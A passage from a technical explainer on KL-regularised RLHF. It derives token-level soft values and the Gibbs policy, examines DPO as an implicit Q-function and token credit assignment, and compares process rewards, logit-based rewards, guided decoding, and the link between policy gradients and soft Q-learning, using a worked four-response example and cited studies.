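| → ∞ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.8 |

The soft value after each token approaches the maximum reward as $\beta$ shrinks and the reference model's average reward as $\beta$ grows, just as it does at the prompt. Both tokens are worth 1 in the limit of small $\beta$, but the optimal probability of A doesn't return to 0.8. The policy divides the gap between the two values by $\beta$, and the gap shrinks only in proportion to $\beta$, so the quotient doesn't vanish.

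### From token probabilities to the Gibbs policy

Multiplying the optimal token probabilities along a response recovers the response-level optimum. Each token contributes its reference probability times $\exp((Q^*-V^*)/\beta)$. Before the last token, each $Q^*$ equals the next state's $V^*$, so all the intermediate values cancel:

$$\prod_t\pi^*(y_t|s_t)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\big((R(x,y)-V^*(x))/\beta\big)$$

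Since $V^*(x)=\beta\log Z(x)$, the right-hand side is the Gibbs policy. In the example, the products match the probabilities from the previous section, where each response is a single action.

| Response | First token | Second token | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.713 | 0.119 | 0.085 |
| AB | 0.713 | 0.881 | 0.628 |
| BA | 0.287 | 0.985 | 0.283 |
| BB | 0.287 | 0.015 | 0.004 |

The objectives themselves are also equal, for every policy and not only the optimal one. The expected reward is plainly the same in both views. For the penalty, the probability of a response is a product over tokens, so its log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Taking the expectation gives the chain rule for the KL divergence, which Brown and colleagues use to show that the two views are equivalent:

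$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big]$$

For the optimal policy at $\beta=0.5$, the KL divergence over whole responses is 0.273 nats, which is the sum of the contributions from the two tokens. The first token contributes 0.022. The second contributes 0.328 after A and 0.061 after B, or 0.251 on average. This average has to be weighted by the trained policy's own frequencies, 0.713 for A and 0.287 for B. Using the reference model's 0.8 and 0.2 would give an incorrect total of 0.296.

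An action can be a single token, a sentence or a block of 20 tokens, and the product of the optimal action probabilities is still the Gibbs policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant of its method in which each action is a complete reasoning step.

### Using the reference model's average reward instead

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) steers a frozen model as it writes, replacing $Q^*$ with the average reward when the reference model finishes the text, which is easier to estimate. Its objective combines that average with the KL cost of the next token, so it would be exactly right if the reference model chose every token after that one. The steered policy chooses those later tokens instead, and it chooses them better than the reference model would.

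In the example, the averages are 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. A policy that uses them starts with A only 64.3% of the time, because the averages understate how often it will go on to write AB rather than AA. Its reward is slightly higher than the optimal policy's (0.918 against 0.911), but its KL divergence is also higher (0.299 against 0.273), and its score on the objective is lower (0.769 against 0.774).

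The loss is tiny with two tokens, but Zhou and colleagues construct simple processes in which steering by the average provably fails to maximise the reward or to stay close to the reference model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their method achieved higher accuracy at a lower KL divergence than two methods that use the average.

Zhang proposes a token-level method whose target has the same form as this imperfect policy, with the model that generated the training data as the reference. He deliberately chooses this target as a single step of improvement. Ordinary returns are enough to estimate its gradient, whereas the optimal soft values would need a separate estimate at every state.

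### Two conventions for Q

Papers define the soft Q-value in two ways, and their formulas look inconsistent until one notices. Brown and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues and Zhang leave the reference model out of $Q^*$, as in the equations above. Rafailov and colleagues treat $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as part of each token's reward, so their Q-value is

$$\tilde Q(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)$$

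The reference model then disappears from the formula for the policy, which becomes $\pi^*(a|s)=\exp((\tilde Q(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta)$. The soft value becomes the unweighted soft maximum of soft Q-learning, so results about that algorithm carry over directly. Both conventions give the same policy and the same $V^*$. They can rank tokens in opposite orders, however, as the first token of the example shows:

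| First token | $Q^*$ | $\tilde Q$ | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.717 | 0.605 | 0.713 |
| B | 0.955 | 0.150 | 0.287 |

B has the higher $Q^*$ because responses that begin with B are more likely to succeed. A has the higher $\tilde Q$ because the reference model writes A four times as often as B. The token with the largest $\tilde Q$ is the most probable token under the optimal policy. The token with the largest $Q^*$ is the one whose probability has risen most relative to the reference model, though the optimal policy may still rarely write it.

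The same difference affects advantages. $Q^*-V^*$ equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is positive for B and negative for A. $\tilde Q-V^*$ equals $\beta\log\pi^*$, which is never positive.

### Discounts and averaged penalties

The equality fails if the discount factor is below 1, which is unusual in RLHF. If $\gamma=0.9$ in the example, the values after the first token shrink by a tenth and the optimal probability of A rises from 0.713 to 0.723. The second-token probabilities don't change, because no discount applies between the last token and its reward. No single $\beta$ in the response-level formula would reproduce both the new first-token probabilities and the unchanged second-token probabilities.

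In a 500-token response with $\gamma=0.99$, the final reward is discounted to 0.7% of its value at the first token. Relative to the reward, the KL penalty on the first token weighs about 150 times as much as the penalty on the last. The optimal policy would therefore stay close to the reference model at the beginning and deviate from it to increase the reward only towards the end.

Averaging the KL penalty over a response's tokens, instead of summing it, is a less obvious departure. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) does this to train a small model to answer questions in languages such as Thai and Korean from English documents, with a larger frozen model as the reference. If every response had the same number of tokens, averaging would just divide $\beta$ by that number, and the Gibbs formula would still hold at the lower temperature.

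Real responses vary in length. In a simple version of the averaged penalty, which divides each response's log-ratio by its length $|y|$, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\Big(\frac{|y|\,(R(x,y)-\lambda(x))}{\beta}-1\Big)$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Length now multiplies the effect of the reward. Take $\beta=50$ and a reward one point above $\lambda$. A response of 100 tokens becomes about 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model, while one of 400 tokens with the same reward becomes about 1,100 times as likely. One point below $\lambda$, the long response loses far more probability than the short one.

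Zhang considers training losses that are zero only when the policy satisfies the optimality equation for every response. Dividing each response's loss by its length changes the path of training but not the policy at which the loss reaches zero, whereas averaging the log-ratio over tokens inside the equation changes that policy.

### Tool outputs and user replies

The explicit formula for $V^*$ relied on the policy choosing everything that it appends to the text. A model that searches the web or holds a conversation doesn't. Someone else's words enter the state, and the model can't fully predict them. The soft Bellman equation then needs an average over what might come back:

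$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^*(s')\big]$$

The policy doesn't control the environment's responses, so the average over them is an ordinary one, taken outside the exponential. The soft maximum applies only to the tokens the policy chooses.

Zhang gives a minimal example of what goes wrong otherwise. A model has only one possible action, which is to call a tool, and the tool succeeds half the time. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0. Every policy is worth 0.5, and there is no KL cost because there is no choice to make. If we treat the tool's output as though the model had chosen it, the response-level formula at $\beta=0.5$ gives

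$$0.5\log(0.5e^2+0.5)\approx0.717$$

This is the value of the text that starts with A in the earlier example, where it was correct because the trained policy could learn to write the right second token. The reference model succeeds half the time in both cases, but here the policy can't learn to make the tool succeed. The Gibbs distribution over full transcripts still has the tool succeeding 88% of the time, which no policy can achieve.

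The formula always overvalues a gamble, and the error grows as $\beta$ shrinks, because the formula's value approaches that of the best possible outcome. Errors from separate gambles add up. Ten independent calls, each equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, are worth 5 in total on average, but the formula values them at 7.17.

Inflated values lead to bad decisions. Suppose the model can either call the tool or give a safe answer worth 0.6, and the reference model does each half the time. At $\beta=0.5$, the correct policy calls the tool 45% of the time. A policy that overvalues the tool call at 0.717 makes it 56% of the time, so it prefers the worse option.

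The Bayesian reading of the Gibbs policy explains where the optimism comes from. In that reading, responses are drawn from the reference model and kept if they pass a test based on reward. When a tool's output is random, some transcripts pass because the policy chose well and others because the output happened to be favourable, and the formula counts both as good choices by the policy. Levine discussed the problem in a 2018 tutorial on control as probabilistic inference. The remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and optimise only the policy's, as the soft Bellman equation does.

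The KL chain rule still holds when transitions are random. The environment's probabilities are the same under either policy, so they cancel from the log-ratio, and the token penalties still sum to the divergence between the transcript distributions. However, the closed form for the optimum no longer holds, so a method that trains towards the Gibbs distribution over transcripts may have a target it can never reach, even though its penalty is correct.

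Tools whose output is fully determined by the text so far, such as a calculator, cause no difficulty. Wang, Hao and colleagues assume the same determinism for household tasks in a simulated environment, where they define the next state as the text, the action and the resulting observation joined together. This assumption can fail even when the simulator contains no randomness. If the prompt doesn't reveal which drawer holds the mug, the result of opening one is random given the text so far.

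In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) explicitly treat transitions as random when they analyse web agents on sites that change over time. Their idealised algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from recent experience and uses them to compute a KL-regularised policy.

### What the token view adds

When the model writes everything itself, the token view adds values for unfinished responses. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation at the optimum gives the form that Wang, Hao and colleagues use:

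$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(sa)-V^*(s)$$

With the reward at the end, each log-ratio before the last token measures how much that token changed the prospects of the response. The example shows what this reveals at $\beta=0.5$:

| Response | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | −0.057 | +0.283 | +0.226 |
| BA | +0.180 | +0.045 | +0.226 |
| AA | −0.057 | −0.717 | −0.774 |
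| BB | +0.180 | −0.955 | −0.774 |

The response-level view gives only the totals, which are equal for AB and BA. The token-level values show that BA was already in a good position after its first token, whereas AB started slightly badly and depended on its second. An algorithm could use these values to select which token to reinforce.

They are exact only for the optimal policy. Zhang notes that the log-ratios of a partly trained model need not satisfy the soft Bellman equation. In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a related token score was no better than chance at separating correct from incorrect solutions to competition mathematics problems.

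The token view also has a place for rewards before the end, such as a point for each correct step of a proof. Zhou and colleagues give the general formula, in which the sum of the remaining token rewards replaces $R$:

$$V^*(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\Big[\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k\ge t}r(s_k,a_k)\Big)\,\Big|\,s_t=s\Big]$$

Suppose that in the example we give a reward of 0.6 as soon as the model writes A as its first token, and subtract 0.6 from the final reward of AA and AB. The soft value after A drops from 0.717 to 0.117, but $Q^*$ for choosing A is still $0.6+0.117=0.717$, so the optimal policy doesn't change. Giving the reward earlier may help an algorithm learn faster, but it can't change the optimum while the totals stay the same. If we gave the 0.6 without subtracting it later, the optimum would move towards A, and a response-level method with rewards of 0.6 for AA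 and 1.6 for AB would have the same optimum.

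## In what sense is a language model a Q-function?

*From r to Q* (Rafailov and colleagues) is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function". Read literally, this is true of every language model, even an untrained one, because any set of token probabilities is the KL-regularised optimum for some reward. The claim becomes informative only when training ties that reward to people's preferences, as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does. Even then, preferences between whole responses don't fully determine how the reward is divided among the tokens.

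### DPO for whole responses

DPO, which Rafailov and other co-authors introduced in 2023, trains a policy directly on pairs of responses, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning loop. The derivation starts from the Gibbs policy, $\pi^*=\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(R/\beta)/Z$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

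Nobody can compute $Z$ for real text, but $\beta\log Z$ cancels from the Bradley–Terry formula, as it did in the derivation of SimPO. DPO then puts the model in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$ and makes the observed choices as probable as possible. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

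This is the usual loss for training a reward model, with $\beta$ times the policy's log-ratio as the score.

In the four-response example, AB has reward 1 and AA has reward 0, so people choose AB over AA 73% of the time. At $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy raises the probability of AB from 0.40 to 0.628 and lowers that of AA from 0.40 to 0.085. The log-ratios multiplied by $\beta$ are 0.226 and −0.774. They differ by 1, as the rewards do, so the optimal policy also predicts 73%. Before training, every log-ratio is zero and the prediction is 50%.

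The DPO loss is lowest at the Gibbs policy if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the comparisons link all the possible responses, and the network can represent any distribution. Under these conditions, DPO and online reinforcement learning have the same optimum, although in practice they often end at different policies.

### Logits as soft Q-values

At each position, a language model's network outputs one number per token, the logit $\ell(s,a)$, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The optimal policy of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is also a softmax:

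$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{e^{\ell(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\ell(s,a')}}\qquad\qquad \pi^*(a|s)=\frac{e^{\tilde Q(s,a)/\beta}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\tilde Q(s,a')/\beta}}$$

Here $\tilde Q=Q^*+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the soft Q-value in the convention that counts the reference model as part of the reward. Setting $\tilde Q=\beta\ell$ makes the two formulas identical, and the soft value becomes $V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{\ell(s,a)}$. The soft Bellman equation then gives the reward for which these are the optimal values:

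$$r(s,a)=\tilde Q(s,a)-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)-V(sa)$$

with $V=0$ once the response has ended.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that this map between rewards and soft Q-functions is one-to-one. If two different rewards had the same Q-function, we could work backwards from the ends of the responses to the first token where the rewards differ. All later rewards agree, so the soft value after that token is the same under both. The token's Q-values must then differ by exactly as much as its rewards, which contradicts the assumption. Every Q-function also comes from some reward, which the equation above computes. The proof depends on the tree structure of text, in which no sequence of tokens leads back to an earlier state. Earlier results of this kind in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, needed a discount factor below 1.

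*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) derives the same map from the chain rule of probability and compares how much computation each direction takes. Computing the rewards from the logits takes a number of operations proportional to vocabulary size times response length, about 2.5 million for a 50-token response with GPT-2's vocabulary. Computing the logits from the rewards requires summing over every possible continuation, on the order of $10^{235}$ texts in this example. Reinforcement learning is a way to approximate this second calculation.

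Blondel and colleagues also bound the effect of approximation error. If no logit is off by more than $\epsilon$, the KL divergence from the exact optimum is at most $2T\epsilon$ for responses of up to $T$ tokens. An error of 0.001 in every logit could therefore produce a divergence of up to 1 nat over 500 tokens. How hard it is for a network to reach this accuracy is an open question. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas the logits at each position must already account for all the ways the text might continue.

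### Shaping and the free shift in the logits

The one-to-one map holds between rewards and Q-functions, but a policy doesn't determine its Q-function. If we add the same constant to every logit at a state $s$, the softmax returns the same probabilities, but the Q-values and the soft value at $s$ all rise by some amount $c(s)$. The reward we compute from them then rises by $c(s)$ for every token chosen at $s$ and falls by $c(s)$ for the token that led to $s$.

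Such a change is an instance of potential-based shaping, which replaces a reward $r$ by

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(sa)-\Phi(s)$$

for some function $\Phi$ of the state, here $-c$. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes the optimal policy. The earlier example of paying 0.6 for a first token A and taking it back from the final reward was shaping, with $\Phi=0.6$ after A and zero elsewhere. Rafailov and colleagues add that shaping doesn't change preferences either. Over a complete response the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(x)$, which is the same for every response to the prompt.

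Each policy thus belongs to a whole family of rewards. If we choose $\Phi=V^*$, the shaped reward is

$$r(s,a)+V^*(sa)-V^*(s)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}$$

The token log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$ is therefore one member of the family and equals the soft advantage $Q^*-V^*$. DPO can write rewards as log-ratios without loss of generality because every family contains exactly one reward of this form. The free shift doesn't affect DPO, which uses only probabilities, but it complicates algorithms that start Q-learning from a pretrained model's logits.

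### The reward as a sum of token log-ratios

Rearranging the last equation expresses each token's reward as $\beta$ times its log-ratio, plus the soft value before the token, minus the soft value after it. Adding these up over a response cancels every soft value except the one at the prompt:

$$\sum_t r(s_t,y_t)=V^*(x)+\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|s_t)}$$

For AB this gives $0.774-0.057+0.283=1$, and for AA $0.774-0.057-0.717=0$. Two responses to the same prompt have the same $V^*(x)$, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula as $\beta\log Z$ did, which gives the DPO loss again.

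The token-level derivation doesn't change the training code, but it shows that the DPO loss remains correct when people's preferences reflect rewards earned along the way, such as a point for each valid step of a proof. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO can learn the optimal policy for any per-token reward, provided that both responses start from the same prompt and are complete.

They also suggest using it for agents that browse the web, with people judging the final answer. Here the derivation runs into the trouble with random tool outputs from the previous section. When the next state is random, the sum picks up an extra term

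$$\sum_t\Big(V^*(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\,\big|\,s_t,y_t\big]\Big)$$

which measures how lucky the agent was, and it differs between transcripts. In the example of the tool that succeeds half the time, people prefer the successful transcript, yet the model had only one possible action, so its log-ratios are zero in both transcripts and no policy can fit the preference.

### What preferences determine

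To see how little the slogan claims without training, take any policy $\pi$ whatever and define a reward by its own log-ratios, $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. At the last token the soft value is

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}=\beta\log 1=0$$

and by induction it is zero at every earlier state as well. The optimal policy for this reward is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, which is $\pi$ itself.

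Suppose a model picks each letter in the four-response example by tossing a coin. At $\beta=0.5$, this model is optimal for a reward of −0.24 for AA and AB, 0.16 for BA and 1.26 for BB. Its logits are valid soft Q-values for that reward, but we can't learn from them whether BB deserves a high score.

Preference training supplies the missing connection, but how fully it does so depends on which responses are compared. Exact choice probabilities for enough pairs to link all four responses determine the differences in reward, and therefore a unique Gibbs policy and a unique log-ratio for every token. With fewer comparisons, different token scores can fit equally well. Suppose that people have compared only AB with BA and chosen each half the time. The optimal policy at $\beta=0.5$ predicts this, since its token log-ratios, multiplied by $\beta$, sum to 0.226 for both responses. But the unmodified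 reference model also predicts it, with a log-ratio of zero on every token. Real datasets cover a tiny share of the possible responses, so how the reward is split among tokens depends largely on how the network generalises.

*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) proves that DPO yields the best estimate of a token reward that adds up to the response's reward. The paper also notes that the quality of the training data determines how well the estimate measures each token's contribution. But the theorem doesn't identify the reward that people had in mind, because every shaped version of that reward fits the same choices.

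Even exact log-ratios may not match the human reason for a verdict. Suppose the judge's rule in the example is that the two letters must differ. Both letters of BA are then equally responsible for its success, but at the optimum the B gets 0.180 and the A only 0.045. This is because the reference model nearly always writes A after B, so a response that begins with B is already almost certain to succeed. Likewise, if a summary names the wrong city, the penalty falls mostly on the first token of the name. The remaining tokens get almost none because they were predictable by then.

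### Evidence on token credit

Rafailov and colleagues looked for credit assignment in Pythia 2.8B after DPO training on summaries of Reddit posts. One post was by a job applicant who had been offered $38,000 and wondered whether to negotiate. They took a correct summary of it and changed the offer to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. When they coloured each token by its log-ratio, both errors stood out, even though the second came after the first, and the scores of the other tokens hardly changed. Their appendix has two more posts, in which an invented "busted knee" and an "iPhone" stand out.

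These examples are hand-picked, and Rafailov and colleagues call the evidence qualitative and ask for larger studies. They don't report how often the method finds an error or flags a correct token. Planted errors are also an easy case, because when two summaries differ in a few words, a model that ranks them correctly has few other tokens to which it can assign the difference in reward. Wang and colleagues' survey of post-training nevertheless describes DPO's capacity for token-level credit assignment as demonstrated.

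Later measurements suggest that the scores take time to settle. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of each token's log-ratio during DPO training. The ranking of tokens gradually approached the final one, but the top fifth at earlier checkpoints overlapped only partly with the top fifth at the end. In a separate run with explicitly learned token weights, the early and final top fifths overlapped by 33.6%, compared with 20% expected by chance. An algorithm that takes token credit from a half-trained model would therefore emphasise many tokens that the finished model does not.

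Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, accept that DPO's log-ratio is a soft advantage at the optimum, but they don't rely on DPO alone to assign credit to individual words. They train models that describe images, and they argue that a preference between two whole descriptions doesn't show which words led to it. Their method gives extra weight to words for which the model makes poor use of the image, and they report improvements on hallucination benchmarks.

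An August 2026 paper by Nguyen and colleagues most directly challenges reading likelihood ratios as credit. It examines training methods that give a model a hint and score each token by how much the hint changes the token's probability. They tested gpt-oss-20b on problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. For each attempted solution, a second language model wrote one helpful explanation and one plausible but wrong explanation, and each token's score was the log-ratio of its probabilities given the two. A random correct solution had a higher average score than a random incorrect one 50.5% of the time (an AUC of 0.505), where guessing would give 50%. Training with these scores reached 24.2–33.9% accuracy across five configurations, compared with 64.2% for training on final answers alone.

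The result was different for biology questions, where the hint was the correct answer. The AUC for Qwen3-8B was between 0.813 and 0.924, and training on the scores improved held-out accuracy by 26.8–28.0%. The model, the hint and the training method all differed from the mathematics experiment, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the difference.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, for such a score to be a faithful guide, at each position it must equal the true action value times a positive constant, plus an offset that is the same for every token. DPO's log-ratio meets this condition at the exact optimum, where it equals $(Q^*-V^*)/\beta$. But $Q^*$ includes future KL penalties and is defined with the optimal policy writing the rest, whereas Nguyen and colleagues use the expected outcome when the current policy continues. Their scores come from hints rather than preference training,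 so the failure on AIME doesn't refute the 2024 claim about DPO. It does show that a log-ratio can resemble an advantage mathematically but carry no information about success, so it is worth checking the log-ratio against outcomes before training on it.

### Why preferred responses can become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones. The loss permits this, since it depends only on the gap between them. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the decline should be expected, from an identity for the average log-ratio over the reference model's own responses:

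$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The average log-ratio is zero when training starts and negative as soon as the policy moves. Engineers commonly prepare the reference model by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. If the reference model matched the distribution of those responses exactly, the same would be true of them, and their average log-probability would have to fall. In an experiment on the Reddit summaries, the log-ratios of both preferred and rejected responses fell after such fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the log-ratios showed little trend, and those of the preferred responses stayed above zero.

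This account has limited explanatory power. The identity holds for every policy that differs from the reference model, good or bad, so we can't use a falling average to judge whether training is going well. The identity also concerns fresh samples from the reference model, and fine-tuning on a finite dataset only makes these similar to the preferred responses. It doesn't predict how far the probabilities will fall or which responses will gain the lost probability. Rafailov and colleagues themselves warn that DPO may shift probability from all the responses in the data to ones outside it.

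At the optimum, $\beta$ times a response's log-ratio equals $R(x,y)-V^*(x)$, so a response becomes more likely than it is under the reference model only if its reward exceeds the soft value of the prompt. If we draw pairs from the reference model in the four-response example and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the preferred responses have an average reward of 0.693 and the rejected ones 0.467.

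| $\beta$ | $V^*$ at the prompt | Preferred: average of $\beta$ × log-ratio | Rejected: average of $\beta$ × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.774 | −0.08 | −0.31 |
| 2 | 0.639 | +0.05 | −0.17 |

On average, the preferred responses become more likely at $\beta=2$ and less likely at $\beta=0.5$. When $\beta$ is small, the soft value is close to the best available reward, and a preferred response may have a lower reward than that. Correct training can therefore make preferred responses less likely, even without fine-tuning on them, though in practice the decline can also occur because the policy drifts towards text that nobody compared.

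### Process rewards from outcome labels

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which helps to train and check mathematical reasoning, but people or expensive automated procedures usually have to label the steps. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) avoids the step labels by training a log-ratio to predict whether the final answer is correct. The method then scores an unfinished solution by the running total

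$$\beta\sum_{i\le t}\log\frac{\pi(y_i|s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|s_i)}$$

If we define the reward of a complete response as its total log-ratio, the sum of the log-ratios over the tokens so far is exactly the soft value of the unfinished response. The method outperformed the baselines on MATH, a set of competition problems, and took far fewer resources to develop. Adding step labels from an existing dataset did not improve it further.

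The running total is exact for the reward the network has learned, but that reward may not match whether the solution is correct. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, argue that training constrains only the total for a complete response and leaves the scores of individual steps "weakly identified", so a network can credit formatting habits that happen to accompany correct answers. They instead train the network so that the score of every unfinished solution, divided by its length, predicts whether the attempt eventually succeeded.

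| Training of the log-ratio (Qwen3-0.6B) | Locating errors by step (F1) | Accuracy when choosing the best of several solutions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 27.8 | 25.1 |
| Outcome of complete solutions | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Outcome at every unfinished solution | 39.1 | 28.1 |

Training directly on unfinished solutions improves error location by more than 11 points, but improves the choice among complete solutions by only 2 or 3. We would expect this pattern if the totals were roughly right but poorly split among the steps. Part of the gap may come from a change of format, since the solutions in ProcessBench, the error-location benchmark, look different from those in the training data. The scores that Gao and colleagues train also now reflect how often the model that generated the data goes on to succeed, rather than the soft values of the optimal policy.

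*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares log-ratio rewards with ordinary reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal state with a dedicated output layer. The log-ratio rewards tend to generalise worse, especially to data unlike the training data, even when both use the same network, data and loss.

### Rewards from a base model's logits

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, apply the same map to models that have never seen a preference. They point out that next-token prediction solves a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the training text is the work of an expert. The logits are then the expert's soft Q-values, and subtracting the soft value of the next state gives a reward for each token. With $\alpha$ as the temperature and no reference model, these rewards sum over a response to

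$$\hat R(x,y)=\alpha\log\hat\pi(y|x)+V(x)$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the language model. For a given prompt, the method therefore ranks responses by how likely the model was to write them. A prompt can change the standard of judgement. With instructions for academic writing, for instance, the reward was 76.89% accurate on academic preferences.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used this way averaged 70.2% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The best of four trained reward models averaged 70.1%. Qwen's advantage came mainly from chat, where it scored 84.7% and the trained models scored at most 71.2%, but the best trained models did better on mathematics, code and safety. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own logits as the reward, and its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. They describe these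 results as initial.

The Gibbs formula suggests that the improvement came from sharpening the model, which makes likely responses more likely. With the starting model as the reference, the optimum for this reward is proportional to $\hat\pi(y|x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$, so reinforcement learning adds no new information about which answers are correct. Sharpening helps if the model's most likely answers tend to be right, and the benchmarks suggest that they often are in mathematics. For open-ended writing, *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) identifies a "triviality bias" in rewards based on a model's own confidence and addresses it by comparing a specialist model with a generalist one.

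Li and colleagues show theoretically that fine-tuning on the model's own reward can reduce how much errors accumulate over a long response. As the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes, their theory assumes that the training data is near-optimal expert work, which is a strong assumption for internet text. Li and colleagues also accept that the expert's true reward cannot be recovered even from complete knowledge of the expert's policy, because many rewards explain the same behaviour. They instead prove a bound on errors in comparing responses, and warn that a model trained on its own judgement may amplify its biases.

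### Search and steering with a frozen model

Soft values can also guide a model while it writes. Suppose that a search program looks for the best next $K$ tokens by adding up their rewards, the terms $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the soft value of the state it reaches. By the telescoping sum, this total is

$$V^*(x)+\sum_{t=1}^{K}\beta\log\pi^*(y_t|s_t)$$

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that searching with a reward and its optimal value function is equivalent to searching for the most likely text under the optimal policy. If DPO has found that policy, the search needs no separate value network.

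Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most likely partial texts at each step. GPT-4 compared summaries of 256 held-out Reddit posts by DPO-trained Pythia 2.8B models with the preferred summaries in the dataset. Using five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10–15%, which they consider comparable to the gains from value-guided search in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, despite GPT-4's known bias towards longer summaries. They interpret this as overoptimisation of the learned reward. The identity doesn't predict the growth in length, since each additional token can only lower the total probability of a text.

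Searching for the most likely response also does not maximise the KL-regularised objective. In the four-response example at $\beta=0.5$, a perfect search on the optimal policy would always write AB, which earns the full reward but scores lower on the objective than sampling from the same policy. A judge who looks only at quality can prefer the responses found by search even though the resulting policy is too far from the reference model.

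To sample from the optimal policy without changing a large model's weights, a program can multiply the model's token probabilities by $\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\beta)$ and renormalise. In proxy tuning, the multiplier is a small model's token probability after fine-tuning divided by its probability before. Rafailov and colleagues explain that this can work because, if the fine-tuned small model is optimal, the ratio equals $\exp((Q^*-V^*)/\beta)$, and renormalising removes $V^*$. These values were computed for the small model's continuations, so the result is exact only if they are also right for the large model. Controlled decoding and Q♯ avoid this mismatch because they learn their values from the large model's own completions.

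## Are policy gradients and soft Q-learning the same algorithm?

Policy gradients and soft Q-learning make the same update when they take a single gradient step on fresh samples, except that they can weight the training of the value function differently. If we write a soft Q-function in terms of a policy and a value function, the gradient of its squared error splits into the KL-regularised policy gradient and a gradient that trains the value function. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) proves this for any reference policy, so the result covers RLHF. The methods diverge when a program takes several gradient steps on the same samples, as RLHF code usually does.

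### Differentiating the squared error

For whole responses, the soft Q-value is just the reward, so soft Q-learning becomes regression. A network supplies a policy $\pi_\theta$ and an estimate $V_\theta(x)$ of the prompt's soft value, which together define

$$Q_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+V_\theta(x)$$

This is the log-ratio formula from the previous section, with trainable quantities in place of the optimal ones. Training minimises $L=\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(Q_\theta-R)^2]$ over sampled responses. If we hold the sampling distribution fixed, the chain rule gives

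$$\nabla L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\nabla\log\pi_\theta+\nabla V_\theta\big)\Big(V_\theta+\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-R\Big)\Big]$$

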